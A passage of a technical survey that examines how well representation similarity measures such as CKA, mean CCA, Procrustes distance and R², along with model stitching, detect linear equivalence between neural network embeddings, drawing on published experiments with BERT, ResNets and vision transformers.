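Researchers often test similarity measures on pairs of representations whose relation they already know. Such pairs are easy to make for the linear equivalence in the theorem. Multiplying a set of embeddings by an invertible matrix gives a linearly equivalent pair, so a suitable measure should return its maximum. Deleting a direction from the embeddings gives a pair that is not linearly equivalent, because no matrix can recover the deleted direction, so the measure should return a lower value. Most published tests base the right answer on something else, such as layer depth or classifier accuracy, so a measure can fail them and still correctly detect linear equivalence.

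### Deleting directions from BERT

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest of its 768. At each step they compared the remainder with the original layer. They also trained a linear classifier on the remainder to tell positive from negative sentences, to check how much useful information was left. They counted a deletion as detected once it changed a similarity score more than a change of random seed did.

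| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA detected the damage, only about 23 components were left and the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to below 65%, more than halfway to the 50% expected from guessing.

CKA reacts so late because it squares the variances. The CKA between the original and what remains after a deletion is the square root of the remaining share of Σλᵢ². If the 768 variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the 23 largest hold 52% of the variance but 97.5% of the sum of squares, so CKA is still 0.99 after the other 745 directions are deleted. The squared Procrustes distance is then 0.56 on its scale from 0 to 2. Mean CCA, divided by the original width, is 23/768, or 0.03, because deleting any direction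 lowers it by 1/768, whatever that direction's variance.

This test bears fairly directly on the theorem, because BERT belongs to the model family and deleting even one direction destroys linear equivalence. Two final layers can therefore have a CKA of 0.99 even when one has lost nearly every direction. The match with the theorem is imperfect because BERT applies one more small nonlinear layer before it scores the tokens, so its last layer comes one step before the embedding f(x). The detection thresholds also depend on the distance each measure gives between models trained from different seeds. This distance is large for PWCCA, so a deletion must produce a large PWCCA distance to be detected, which makes the measure's early detection more impressive.

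*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on the first and last layers of ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. CKA's average threshold was 99%, compared with 96% for one newer measure and 90.25% for another, which the paper proposes.

### Replacing one direction with noise

The dependence on squared variance also appears when one changes a single direction. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, took recordings from monkeys' brains, replaced one principal component with random noise of the same variance, and compared the result with the original. If the component has variance λₖ, they derive approximately

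CKA = 1 − λₖ² / Σ λᵢ²

NBS = 1 − λₖ / Σ λᵢ,

where NBS, normalised Bures similarity, is the cosine form of Procrustes distance. The scores that they computed on five sets of recordings closely followed both formulas.

If a representation has six directions, one with 50% of the variance and five with 10% each, replacing one of the small directions lowers CKA only to 0.97 but NBS to 0.90. Replacing the large one lowers CKA to 0.17 and NBS to 0.50. With enough inputs, mean CCA would be about 0.83 in both cases, because five of the six directions still match.

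Cloos and colleagues also started from random numbers and adjusted them to raise their similarity to the recordings until the score was close to 1. Under CKA, the artificial data matched the component with the most variance first and the weaker ones only at very high scores, whereas under Procrustes distance the weaker components appeared much earlier. For recordings from the frontal eye field, a region involved in eye movements, a classifier could still decode less about the monkey's task from artificial data with a CKA close to 1 than from the recordings. They then optimised pairs of measures together on the same recordings and found that a high Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA, but not the other way round.

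The theorem does not cover brain recordings, but the result on decoding still applies. If two representations are linearly equivalent, a new linear classifier trained on either one can do equally well. Data that score close to 1 on CKA but support worse decoding therefore cannot be linearly equivalent to the original. The order in which the components appear is weaker evidence because, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on the optimisation method as well as the measure.

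### Moving a few inputs

Large variance need not be a property of the whole dataset, since a few inputs far from the rest can create it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens when one copies a set of embeddings and moves some of the copies a distance c in a single direction. Let ρ be the share of inputs that stay in place and μ their mean embedding. (Davari and colleagues use ρ for this share, which has nothing to do with correlations.) As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

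ρ / (1 − ρ) · ‖μ‖² / E‖x‖² · √D_X,

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of the centred embeddings and D_X their effective number of dimensions. The limit has this form because almost all the variance of the copy ends up along one direction, which records only whether an input has moved. CKA then compares the whole original representation with that one piece of information.

Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. Nothing changed within either cube, and the two remained separate. CKA between the original and altered sets of points quickly fell below 0.2 as the distance grew, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11.

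Mean CCA hardly changes in this experiment because the original and the copy have identical coordinates in every direction perpendicular to the shift. At least 999 of the 1,000 canonical correlations are therefore exactly 1, so mean CCA cannot fall below 0.999. This bound holds whichever inputs are shifted and however far. The original and the copy are linearly equivalent except in one direction, which mean CCA reflects and CKA does not.

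Moving a single input's embedding far enough can have the same effect. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, moving one embedding by about 38 times the typical length lowers CKA to roughly 0.7, and moving it by 120 times the typical length lowers it to about 0.1. As the distance grows, CKA approaches 0.0007, the chance level for unrelated data. Davari and colleagues also needed a large distance when they tried this on a network trained on CIFAR-10.

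Another test shifted the representations of a whole class of images in the last layer before the network's output, in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier still sorted both with more than 90% accuracy. The shift preserved the labels, but the classifier's probabilities may have changed, so the pair may not satisfy the theorem's premise.

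Davari and colleagues point out that such a shift has no effect on a network's output if the next layer's weights are perpendicular to it. In the final layer, every difference of unembeddings is then perpendicular to the shift, so the diversity condition fails and the shift is not a counterexample to the theorem. Such shifts matter for image classifiers with ten classes, because their unembeddings constrain the representations in at most nine directions and leave them free to vary in the others.

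*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a similar effect for noise. If two representations carry the same signal in k dimensions, and one also contains strong noise in many directions that do not affect the task, their CKA over P inputs is at most on the order of √(k/P), or about 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Mean CCA would not help, because it weights noisy directions and signal directions equally. At the final layer, noise can leave the outputs unchanged only if the diversity condition fails.

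#### Training a network towards a chosen score

Davari and colleagues then trained a network further to change its CKA scores. They trained it to reproduce its original outputs while reaching chosen values of CKA between its layers. Its accuracy, initially 85.9%, was 85.5% when they made all its layers look alike under CKA and 85.4% when they made them look different. They also made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with an accuracy of at least 85.3%. In the version whose layers looked alike, part of one class had moved away from all the other images, so the training had produced the same kind of shift, though neither goal specified it.

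This is strong evidence that CKA between layers can change without much effect on accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the theorem, because most of the scores involve hidden layers, the network has only ten classes, and Davari and colleagues report accuracy rather than the distance between the old and new output probabilities.

#### Inputs that dominate without any manipulation

Extreme inputs also arise in ordinary training. Earlier work found that very deep or wide image networks contain long runs of layers whose pairwise CKA is close to 1, which appear as a bright block in a plot of the scores for all pairs of layers. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small group of images. In the affected layers, the first principal component explains most of the variance, and a few images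 lie orders of magnitude further along it than the median image.

These images look alike in some simple way, but the shared feature depends on the seed. They had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another. To confirm that these images caused the block, Nguyen and colleagues recomputed CKA without them. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

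Dominant images can make two models trained from different seeds look unrelated. When one component holds nearly all the variance in each model, CKA is close to the squared correlation between those two components. If 5% of the images dominate one model and a different 5% dominate the other, CKA is about 0.003, however well the models agree on the remaining 90%. Nguyen and colleagues found the blocks highly dissimilar across seeds.

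These experiments concern hidden layers of classifiers, which the theorem does not cover. The remedy applies to final layers too, where researchers can also report CKA without the inputs that have the longest embeddings.

### Finding the same layer in another network

CKA is popular in large part because it passes a test with a known answer. Kornblith and colleagues took networks with the same architecture but different starting weights and tested whether each measure would match each layer of one network to the layer at the same depth in the other. CKA did this reliably, even between networks of different widths, whereas the measures based on CCA largely failed.

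Ding and colleagues ran a related test on five pairs of BERT models with different seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so seed had a larger effect than depth. CKA did better, with layer 7 closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own. Procrustes distance fell in between and distinguished layers that were at least four or five apart.

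These tests check whether a measure matches layers by depth, not whether the layers are linearly equivalent. Suppose that layer 8 of a network is an invertible linear map of layer 7. Any measure that is invariant to such maps gives both layers the same score against a layer of another network, so it can't distinguish them. CKA can give them different scores because the map changes the variances. The layer with the higher score may be the correct match by depth, but the scores don't show whether either layer is linearly related to the one in the other network.

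PWCCA's result on BERT could also be correct about linear relations. Each BERT layer adds its result to its input, so neighbouring layers of one model may well be closer to linearly equivalent than the same layer in two separately trained models. The theorem does not apply to layer 7, and even final layers are predicted to be linearly equivalent only when the models' outputs agree. The layer-matching test assumes that models trained from two seeds are alike, but a test of the theorem would have to check whether they are.

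Ding and colleagues attribute CCA's failure to noise. They argue that random initialisation mostly affects the unimportant components, which CCA weights as heavily as the others. If they are right, the low score accurately reflects how many directions differ, though many of those directions may have little influence on the outputs. The logit variances would show how much influence they have.

### Whether a measure should respect scale

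Researchers choose different tests because they disagree about which differences between representations matter. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge that the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map of a layer's activations. They still reject invariance to such maps, because a measure with this invariance gives two networks that match only in their large principal components the same score as two that match only in their small ones.

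They support this with evidence about training. In linear models, gradient descent converges first along the input directions with the most variance, and if training stops early, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, would not help training so much if scale were irrelevant. Distances between activations, which depend mainly on the large components, are also useful in practice, for instance in style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another.

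Under the theorem, the likelihood does not fix the scale of the embeddings, because the unembeddings can cancel any stretch of them. If separate runs still end up with similar scales, something else must be the cause, such as the starting weights, the optimiser or a penalty on large weights. A high CKA between two runs is then a result of training that the theorem does not predict or require.

Separate runs also do not always share their largest principal components. The networks in Kornblith and colleagues' example did, but in the larger networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the first component differed sharply between seeds. Nguyen and colleagues also suppressed the dominant component during training without harming performance on new images, so its size was not essential to the task in those networks.

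Kornblith and colleagues also object that linearly invariant measures fail when a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Davari and colleagues answer that this need not happen in small networks or in the final layers of large ones, which often have far fewer dimensions than the dataset has inputs. They see no reason to rule out the invariance in such cases. Their answer is relevant here because the theorem concerns final layers.

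Davari and colleagues also tested CKA on pairs of representations that are linearly equivalent by construction, the most direct test of CKA against the theorem's conclusion. They multiplied artificial embeddings by random invertible matrices, whose entries came from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. CKA fell to about 0 even when μ and σ were both small. They had expected it to stay only slightly below 1 because the two representations differ by a simple transformation.

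CKA ignores uniform rescaling, so only the ratio of μ to σ matters, and this change can be large even when both are small. If the embeddings have equal variance in 1,000 directions, CKA should be about 0.71 when μ is 0 and about 0.06 when μ equals σ, because a nonzero mean stretches one direction far more than the rest. The experiment confirms that CKA is the wrong measure for linear equivalence, since mean CCA would be 1 throughout, and the size of the drop in CKA depends on how uneven the stretching is.

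Even someone who wants a measure that reflects geometry need not choose CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can have all distances between inputs in the same order, and therefore the same nearest neighbours for every input, yet still fail a criterion based on CKA.

### Scores compared with behaviour

Besides relying on intuitions about seeds and layers, Ding and colleagues tested whether a measure's distances track differences in behaviour. In each set of representations they collected, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They ranked the others by their distance from it and by their difference in accuracy, then computed the correlation between the two rankings.

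| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
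| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

These results are all for versions of BERT. As in the simpler tests, CKA performs best when depth varies and PWCCA performs best when components are missing. Procrustes distance is usually close to the best, and Ding and colleagues suggest that a new measure could build on it.

The result for misleading sentence pairs makes the layer-matching test harder to interpret. The experiment used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed similarly on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy on misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA tracked these differences best, even though it was computed only from the representations of ordinary pairs. At least some of its sensitivity to seeds therefore reflects real differences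 between models, and a test that treats all variation between seeds as noise would penalize PWCCA for detecting them.

Procrustes distance is still not the right measure for testing the theorem. Ding and colleagues consider two representations with the same principal directions but different variances. The two are linearly equivalent, so a test of the theorem should give them a distance of zero. All the CCA measures do, though Ding and colleagues regard this as a defect.

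The benchmark also measures behaviour by accuracy, and two models can have equal accuracy but different outputs. The fine-tuned models depart further from the theorem's assumptions, because the differences between their unembeddings cannot span the embedding space. Three classes give at most two linearly independent differences, while the embeddings have 768 or 512 dimensions.

A larger benchmark, ReSi, by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), covers image, language and graph networks with six tests. Two check whether similarity scores follow differences between models in accuracy and in outputs. In the other four, the right answer is known from how the models were trained (on partly random labels, with misleading shortcuts, or with altered inputs) or from the order of layers within a network. No measure did best in all three domains.

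The ReSi test on outputs is the closest to the theorem, because it relates differences between representations to differences between predictions. But it measures how much predictions differ by label disagreement and Jensen–Shannon divergence, and neither limits how far apart two models' embeddings can be. Even a perfect measure of linear equivalence could therefore score poorly on this test. The tests with random labels and shortcuts check whether a measure can group models by how they were trained. Models in the same group need not be linearly equivalent, so these tests are not relevant to the theorem.

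### Comparing representations with known factors

Researchers in nonlinear ICA face a related problem when they check whether a model has recovered the known hidden factors behind artificial data. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the usual scores without training any models. They generated factors, applied a known transformation to them, and treated the result as a model's representation, so any error had to come from the score.

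The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each coordinate of the representation with one factor, so it tests for recovery up to reordering and rescaling. It should have been well below 1 when the representation was a linear mixture of all the factors, but it rose with the correlation between the factors, reaching 0.97. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors approaches 1. This happens because, when the factors are nearly the same variable, any mixture of them correlates strongly with each one.

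This is a false positive for the claim that the model has separated the factors, but not for linear identifiability, because an invertible mixture is linearly equivalent to the factors. R², the share of the factors' variance that a linear regression explains, suits the linear claim better because it stays at 1 for such a mixture whether or not the factors are correlated. Another common score, DCI-D, measures how far each coordinate helps predict only one factor. It fell to nearly 0 for some mixtures, which would be a false negative for a linear claim.

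Small samples cause another kind of false positive. Joshi and colleagues replaced the representation with noise and found an MCC of 0.83 when the noise had half as many coordinates as there were samples. R² stayed close to 0 at every size they tried, because they fitted the regression on 80% of the samples and scored it on the rest.

They advise against MCC whenever the number of coordinates m exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples n, but scoring pure noise with the same m and n is a safer check than any fixed ratio. Their own approximation for the noise score, √(2 log m / n), does not depend only on the ratio of m to n. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, it gives about 0.05, although the ratio is again one half. The score of 0.83 was high because there were very few samples.

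R² also has limits. Joshi and colleagues found that it drops sharply when a representation encodes each factor as several nonlinear copies. The low score is correct for testing a linear claim, but it would be misleading as a measure of how much information the representation contains. When the representation omits some factors, R² falls to the share of factors that remain if the factors are independent, and falls less if they are correlated, because the remaining factors partly predict the missing ones.

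The last of these limits matters most for the theorem, where the other model's embeddings take the place of the known factors. Suppose one model's embedding has ten coordinates with equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. The second model's embedding reproduces five of these coordinates, and its other five contain only noise. With plenty of data, R² for predicting the first embedding from the second is 0.94, although half the directions are missing. If the first embedding's coordinates were independent, R² would be 0.50. Mean CCA is 0.50 in both cases.

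## Stitching one model into another

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's embeddings in place of its own, whereas mean CCA, R² and CKA only compare the two sets of embeddings. Stitching gives an accuracy or a loss, which is easier to interpret than a similarity score. But stitching at the final layer can succeed even when the models' embeddings are not linearly equivalent, and for common image classifiers it is almost certain to succeed.

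### The procedure

Model stitching connects two trained networks whose weights stay fixed. An input goes through the first network, the sender, up to a chosen layer. A small map T transforms the sender's representation, and the result goes through the remaining layers of the second network, the receiver. Only T is fitted. The test compares the stitched network's accuracy or loss on new inputs with that of the receiver alone.

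T is usually an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A more flexible map could learn the task by itself, and we could then learn little about the sender from the result. In a convolutional network, which represents an image as a grid of vectors, the same map applies at every position. In a transformer, it applies to every token.

Let r′(x) be the sender's representation of input x, r(x) the receiver's own representation, and h the rest of the receiver. Direct matching chooses T to minimise the average of

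‖T r′(x) − r(x)‖².

This is a linear regression with an exact solution. Task-loss matching instead minimises the average of

loss( h(T r′(x)), target )

by gradient descent through the receiver's frozen layers.

The target can be the correct label, as in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021), or the receiver's own output probabilities. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compares both targets and reports that the results were highly correlated. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) reports that the two can behave differently. The choice matters for the theorem because the theorem is about probabilities rather than labels.

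### The map that the theorem predicts

After a stitch at the final layer, the receiver only takes inner products with its unembeddings and applies the softmax. The receiver has embeddings f and unembeddings g, and the sender has f′ and g′. If the two models satisfy the theorem's conditions, then f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x. Stitching with T = A gives the receiver the embedding it would have computed, so the stitched model has the same output distribution as the receiver. Since A depends only on the unembeddings, one could build this stitch from the two models' final-layer weights, without any activations.

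This is a consequence of the theorem, not an experimental result. Testing it on trained models would take some care, because part of the agreement is automatic. The formula uses m + 1 selected outputs and defines A so that LᵀA = L′ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by f′(x) shows that the stitched model's log ratios for those outputs equal the sender's, however different the two models are. If the models have only m + 1 outputs, the stitched model always reproduces the sender's whole distribution.

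For example, suppose the receiver is the cat, dog and bird classifier and the sender is the version with doubled unembeddings. The two models have identical embeddings, so direct matching finds the identity map. But the formula gives A = 2I, where I is the identity matrix, so the stitched model doubles each embedding. For input a, it gives "cat" a probability of 88%, as the sender does, while the receiver gives 72%. The stitched model reproduces the sender's outputs exactly, even though A is not the map between the embeddings. A test therefore has to compare the stitched model with the receiver.

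With more than m + 1 outputs, one can fit A to all the unembeddings at once. Let G and G′ be the m×k matrices whose columns are the centred unembeddings of the receiver and the sender. The A that minimises ‖AᵀG − G′‖² is

A = (GGᵀ)⁻¹ G G′ᵀ.

With this A, the stitched model's centred logits are P u′(x). Here u′(x) is the vector of the sender's centred logits, and P projects it onto the m-dimensional space of logit vectors that the receiver can produce. The receiver's own logits u(x) already lie in that space, so by Pythagoras's theorem

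‖u′ − u‖² = ‖u′ − Pu′‖² + ‖Pu′ − u‖².

Averaged over inputs, the left side is the squared logit distance between the two models, and the last term is the squared logit distance between the stitched model and the receiver. The stitched model is therefore at least as close to the receiver as the sender is. If we already know that the two models have similar outputs, a good score for this stitch adds no information.

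The size of ‖u′ − Pu′‖² is more informative. It is zero when the two models' unembeddings are linearly equivalent. For unrelated models with a width of 768 and 50,000 tokens, the projection would keep about 1.5% of the squared length of the sender's logits by chance. Keeping nearly all of it would be good evidence of shared structure, though a few dominant directions could account for much of that length. The squared distance between A f′(x) and f(x) is at most ‖Pu′ − u‖² / σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of G. This bound is similar to the one on d_rep.

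### Why a fitted stitch is close to a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. For a probe on the sender's embeddings, the logits are W f′(x), where W can be any k×m matrix. Task-loss matching at the final layer gives the logits GᵀT f′(x), where T is free and G is fixed. Every final-layer stitch is therefore a linear probe with W = GᵀT.

With few classes, every linear probe is also a stitch. If there are at most m + 1 classes and the differences between the receiver's unembeddings are linearly independent, any given W can be produced by some T, up to a shift shared by all the logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has at most nine independent differences in 512 dimensions, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes has at most 999 in 2,048 dimensions. In both cases, the best stitch just before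 the classifier should perform exactly as well as the best linear probe. Replacing the receiver's unembeddings with random vectors would not change this.

A stitch between two such classifiers trained on the same task can always be as accurate as the sender, no matter how the receiver arranges its embeddings. This is because the sender's final layer is a linear classifier on its embeddings, and some T reproduces it exactly. High accuracy therefore shows that a linear classifier can recover the classes from the sender's embeddings, which the sender's own accuracy had already shown.

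Stitching is an informative test when there are more than m + 1 outputs. In the earlier example with four animals in two dimensions, the second model swaps the positions of cats and dogs. An affine map can move any three of its clusters to the right places in the first model, but the fourth lands in the wrong region, so the stitched model's accuracy cannot exceed 75%. Stitching thus detects a difference between two models that both give the right animal a probability of 99.999%. If each model spread the four clusters over three dimensions, an affine map could place all of them correctly and stitching would not detect the difference.

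Stitching is far more constrained in a language model with a width of 768 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens than in these classifiers. A free linear probe on the model's embeddings has 38.4 million weights, while a stitching matrix has about 590,000. The stitch can succeed only if the receiver's unembeddings can express most of what such a probe would need.

Even then, equal accuracy is a weaker criterion than equal probabilities. The stitched model and the receiver share their unembeddings, so L and L′ are the same and the theorem's matrix is the identity. If the receiver meets the diversity condition and the stitched model gives the same probabilities on every input, T f′(x) must equal f(x), which establishes linear equivalence. In practice, one would fit T to the receiver's probabilities instead of the labels and report the logit distance between the stitched model and the receiver.

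Direct matching at the final layer is the regression behind R², so it tests linear equivalence even when there are few classes. When T can be any matrix and the unembeddings span the space, the same T minimizes the error in both the embeddings and the logits, so direct matching also finds the linear stitch with the smallest logit distance from the receiver.

A failed stitch at the final layer is easier to interpret than a successful one. If the models were linearly equivalent, some T would make the stitched model exactly as good as the receiver. The cross-entropy loss is convex in T at this layer, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. So if the stitched model is still clearly worse than the receiver on new inputs after enough training on enough data, the embeddings are not linearly equivalent.

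### The first experiments

Model stitching goes back to *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015). To test whether different image representations capture the same information, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the lower half of one convolutional network to the upper half of another. According to Csiszárik and colleagues, the combined networks often came close to the accuracy of the originals. For early layers, this could happen even if those layers came from a network trained on a different task. For example, early layers from a network trained to recognise places worked in AlexNet, which was trained to recognise objects.

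Bansal and colleagues used the method to test whether all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They fitted their stitches to the correct labels and reported the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the receiver's. On CIFAR-10, they stitched pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These included ResNet-18s of three widths, a much deeper ResNet-164, a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. The penalty was at most 3 percentage points at every layer they tried.

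Bansal and colleagues stitched networks trained on ImageNet without labels into a network trained with labels, and the penalty was at most 5 points. For a similar pair on CIFAR-10, it was at most 3 points, even though the CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. They consider stitching the better guide because it ignores features that are irrelevant to the task. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation lowers its CKA, for example, but a stitch can discard them.

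This is useful for finding out whether a network could use another's features, but it is a drawback for testing the theorem, which predicts an invertible map. A map that discards 1,000 coordinates is not invertible, and stitching cannot distinguish noise from structure that the task doesn't need.

Most of these stitches were also at hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover. A stitch at the end of the network would be a linear probe. The networks trained without labels already had linear probes on frozen features as their classifiers. Their accuracy was around 75%, about the same as the network trained with labels, except for one at 69%. Stitching these networks just before the classifier would amount to training the same kind of probe again, so it would be very unlikely to fail.

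As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at later layers, so the stitching map did not learn the task by itself. The control does not establish that success requires equivalent representations, because an untrained network also lacks the class information that a probe would use.

In another experiment, a sender trained on 25,000 images improved the performance of a receiver trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that more data leads to better versions of the same representation. But a stitched model that outperforms the receiver cannot have the same output distribution as the receiver, so a test of the theorem would count it as a mismatch, just as it would a stitched model that performs worse.

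#### The two fitting methods compared

Csiszárik and colleagues fitted stitches both ways, again between networks with different starting weights, and averaged over ten runs. They used a ten-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, as well as an Inception V1 network that predicts 40 facial attributes.

Task-loss matching reached almost the receiver's accuracy on the ResNet-20. The worst result was 80% of the receiver's accuracy, after the first convolutional layer. Direct matching did much worse overall. Its accuracy collapsed on several layers, but it did well on others, including nearly every layer of the ten-layer network.

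The collapses show that a linear map could not reproduce the receiver's activations closely enough for its later layers to work. Task-loss matching allowed the activations to differ as long as the final answer was right, so the low accuracy of direct matching is more relevant to whether two layers are linearly equivalent. It does not contradict the theorem, because the failures were at hidden layers.

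On later layers, a rotation or reflection performed as well as an unrestricted linear map. The two networks' representations may therefore have almost the same geometry, but regression error would be better evidence of this, because with ten classes many different maps can produce the same accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues also found that pairs with equally good stitches could have different CKA scores. When they limited the rank of the stitching map, they found that the size of a principal component does not directly correspond to how much information it carries. This is another reason to be careful with SVCCA, which drops the small components.

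### Stitches between distant layers

Bansal and colleagues had stitched only between layers at the same depth. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues stitched every residual block of one network into every block of another. They used all 16 ResNets that have one or two blocks in each of four stages, trained them on CIFAR-10 to more than 90% accuracy, and tested all 256 ordered pairs.

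A layer stitched well into every layer at an earlier relative depth in the receiver, although they had expected it to match only one or two layers at a similar depth. A network could still produce the right answer when a representation from near the end of another network was inserted near its beginning. Stitches from or into untrained networks mostly worked poorly, apart from some close to the ends of the network.

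Hernandez and colleagues propose two explanations. The stitch may only need to pass on the class, which later layers represent at least as clearly as earlier ones. Or the stitch may be what they call hacking, producing unrealistic activations that happen to make the receiver give the right answer. They compared the stitched activations with the receiver's normal ones and found larger differences than for directly matched stitches, but not consistently enough to settle which explanation is right.

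The two explanations are compatible. With ten classes, the sender's late layers have already separated the images into clusters. The stitch only needs to move each cluster to a place that the receiver assigns to the right class, even if the receiver's own layers would put those images elsewhere.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found direct evidence that stitching can produce unusual activations. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and stitched layers both between networks and within the same network. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the network's ordinary activations from unusual ones. With task-loss matching, the stitched networks were accurate, but the detector could usually separate their activations from the ordinary ones almost perfectly. Accurate stitches made with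 direct matching produced ordinary activations.

They also tested how often each method picked the right layer. Within one network, that is the layer itself, and between two networks, it is the layer at the same depth.

| Measure | Same ResNet-18 | Same transformer | Two ResNet-18s | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
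| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

A random choice would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time for the transformers, which have twelve. PWCCA matches layers of different networks at exactly these chance rates. As with the earlier tests of layer matching, this result is not evidence against PWCCA as a test of linear equivalence.

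The results within one network are more relevant, because every layer is linearly equivalent to itself. Task-loss matching identified the right layer in only 24% of cases for the transformers. Near ties may explain part of this, since tiny differences decide which layer comes first when all layers reach almost the same accuracy. But the detector found unusual activations even for some stitches from a layer to itself, where T had started as the identity map, which is the right answer, and training had moved it away.

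Suppose the stitching map T is trained on labels at the final layer. If T already classifies every training image correctly, multiplying it by 2 makes each prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the identity map is never optimal. If T is instead trained to match the receiver's own probabilities, the identity map is optimal when a model is stitched to itself, because no other output distribution has a lower cross-entropy with those probabilities.

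Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, based on tests similar to those of Ding and colleagues. When they removed principal components, the rank correlation with differences in probe accuracy was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching judged by accuracy and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. When they varied seed and depth, the correlation was 0.89 to 0.98 for direct matching and 0.42 to 0.91 for PWCCA. Direct matching is therefore a good all-round predictor of probe accuracy. To test linear equivalence, though, one should judge direct matching by its regression error on new inputs, because accuracy again loses most of the information.

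### Stitches between models with nothing in common

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (*Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, 2025) stitched together models that use entirely different information. They trained one ResNet-18 to recognise greyscale handwritten digits and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They then stitched the colour model into the digit model and trained the stitch on colour patches, so that red might count as 0 and green as 1. The stitched model was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with the digit model's 99% on digits, so by the usual standard the two models were fully compatible.

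Smith and colleagues then stitched larger networks, all ResNet-50s. In one pair, a model was trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have altered textures so that networks must rely on shape. In another, the receiver classified ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs, while the sender processed photographs from ten ImageNet classes. In the last case, they replaced the sender with artificial clusters, which they made by adding noise to one random vector per class, and stitched these into an ImageNet model.

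| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy when stitched before the first block | Accuracy when stitched before the classifier | Receiver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 11% | 49% | 76% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong | 15% | 88% | 78% |
| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 5% | 100% | 76% |

The stitches before the classifier behave like linear probes, in that their accuracy depends mainly on how good the sender is. When the ImageNet model is the sender, the accuracy is 74%, close to the 76% it reaches with its own classifier and well above the receiver's 60%. When the Stylized model is the sender, the accuracy is 49%, and that model's own accuracy on stylized pictures is only 56%. The noise scores 100% because a linear classifier can easily separate tight random clusters in 2,048 dimensions.

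Smith and colleagues also think stitching works here because the representations are well clustered. When they added more noise to the clusters in the digit experiment, the stitched model's accuracy fell.

They also stitched a digit model to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitches worked well, especially in the later layers. Every layer is linearly equivalent to itself through the identity map, but the fitted map cannot be the identity, because the model would then still classify a 7 as a 7. So a stitch between linearly equivalent representations can succeed without finding the map that relates them.

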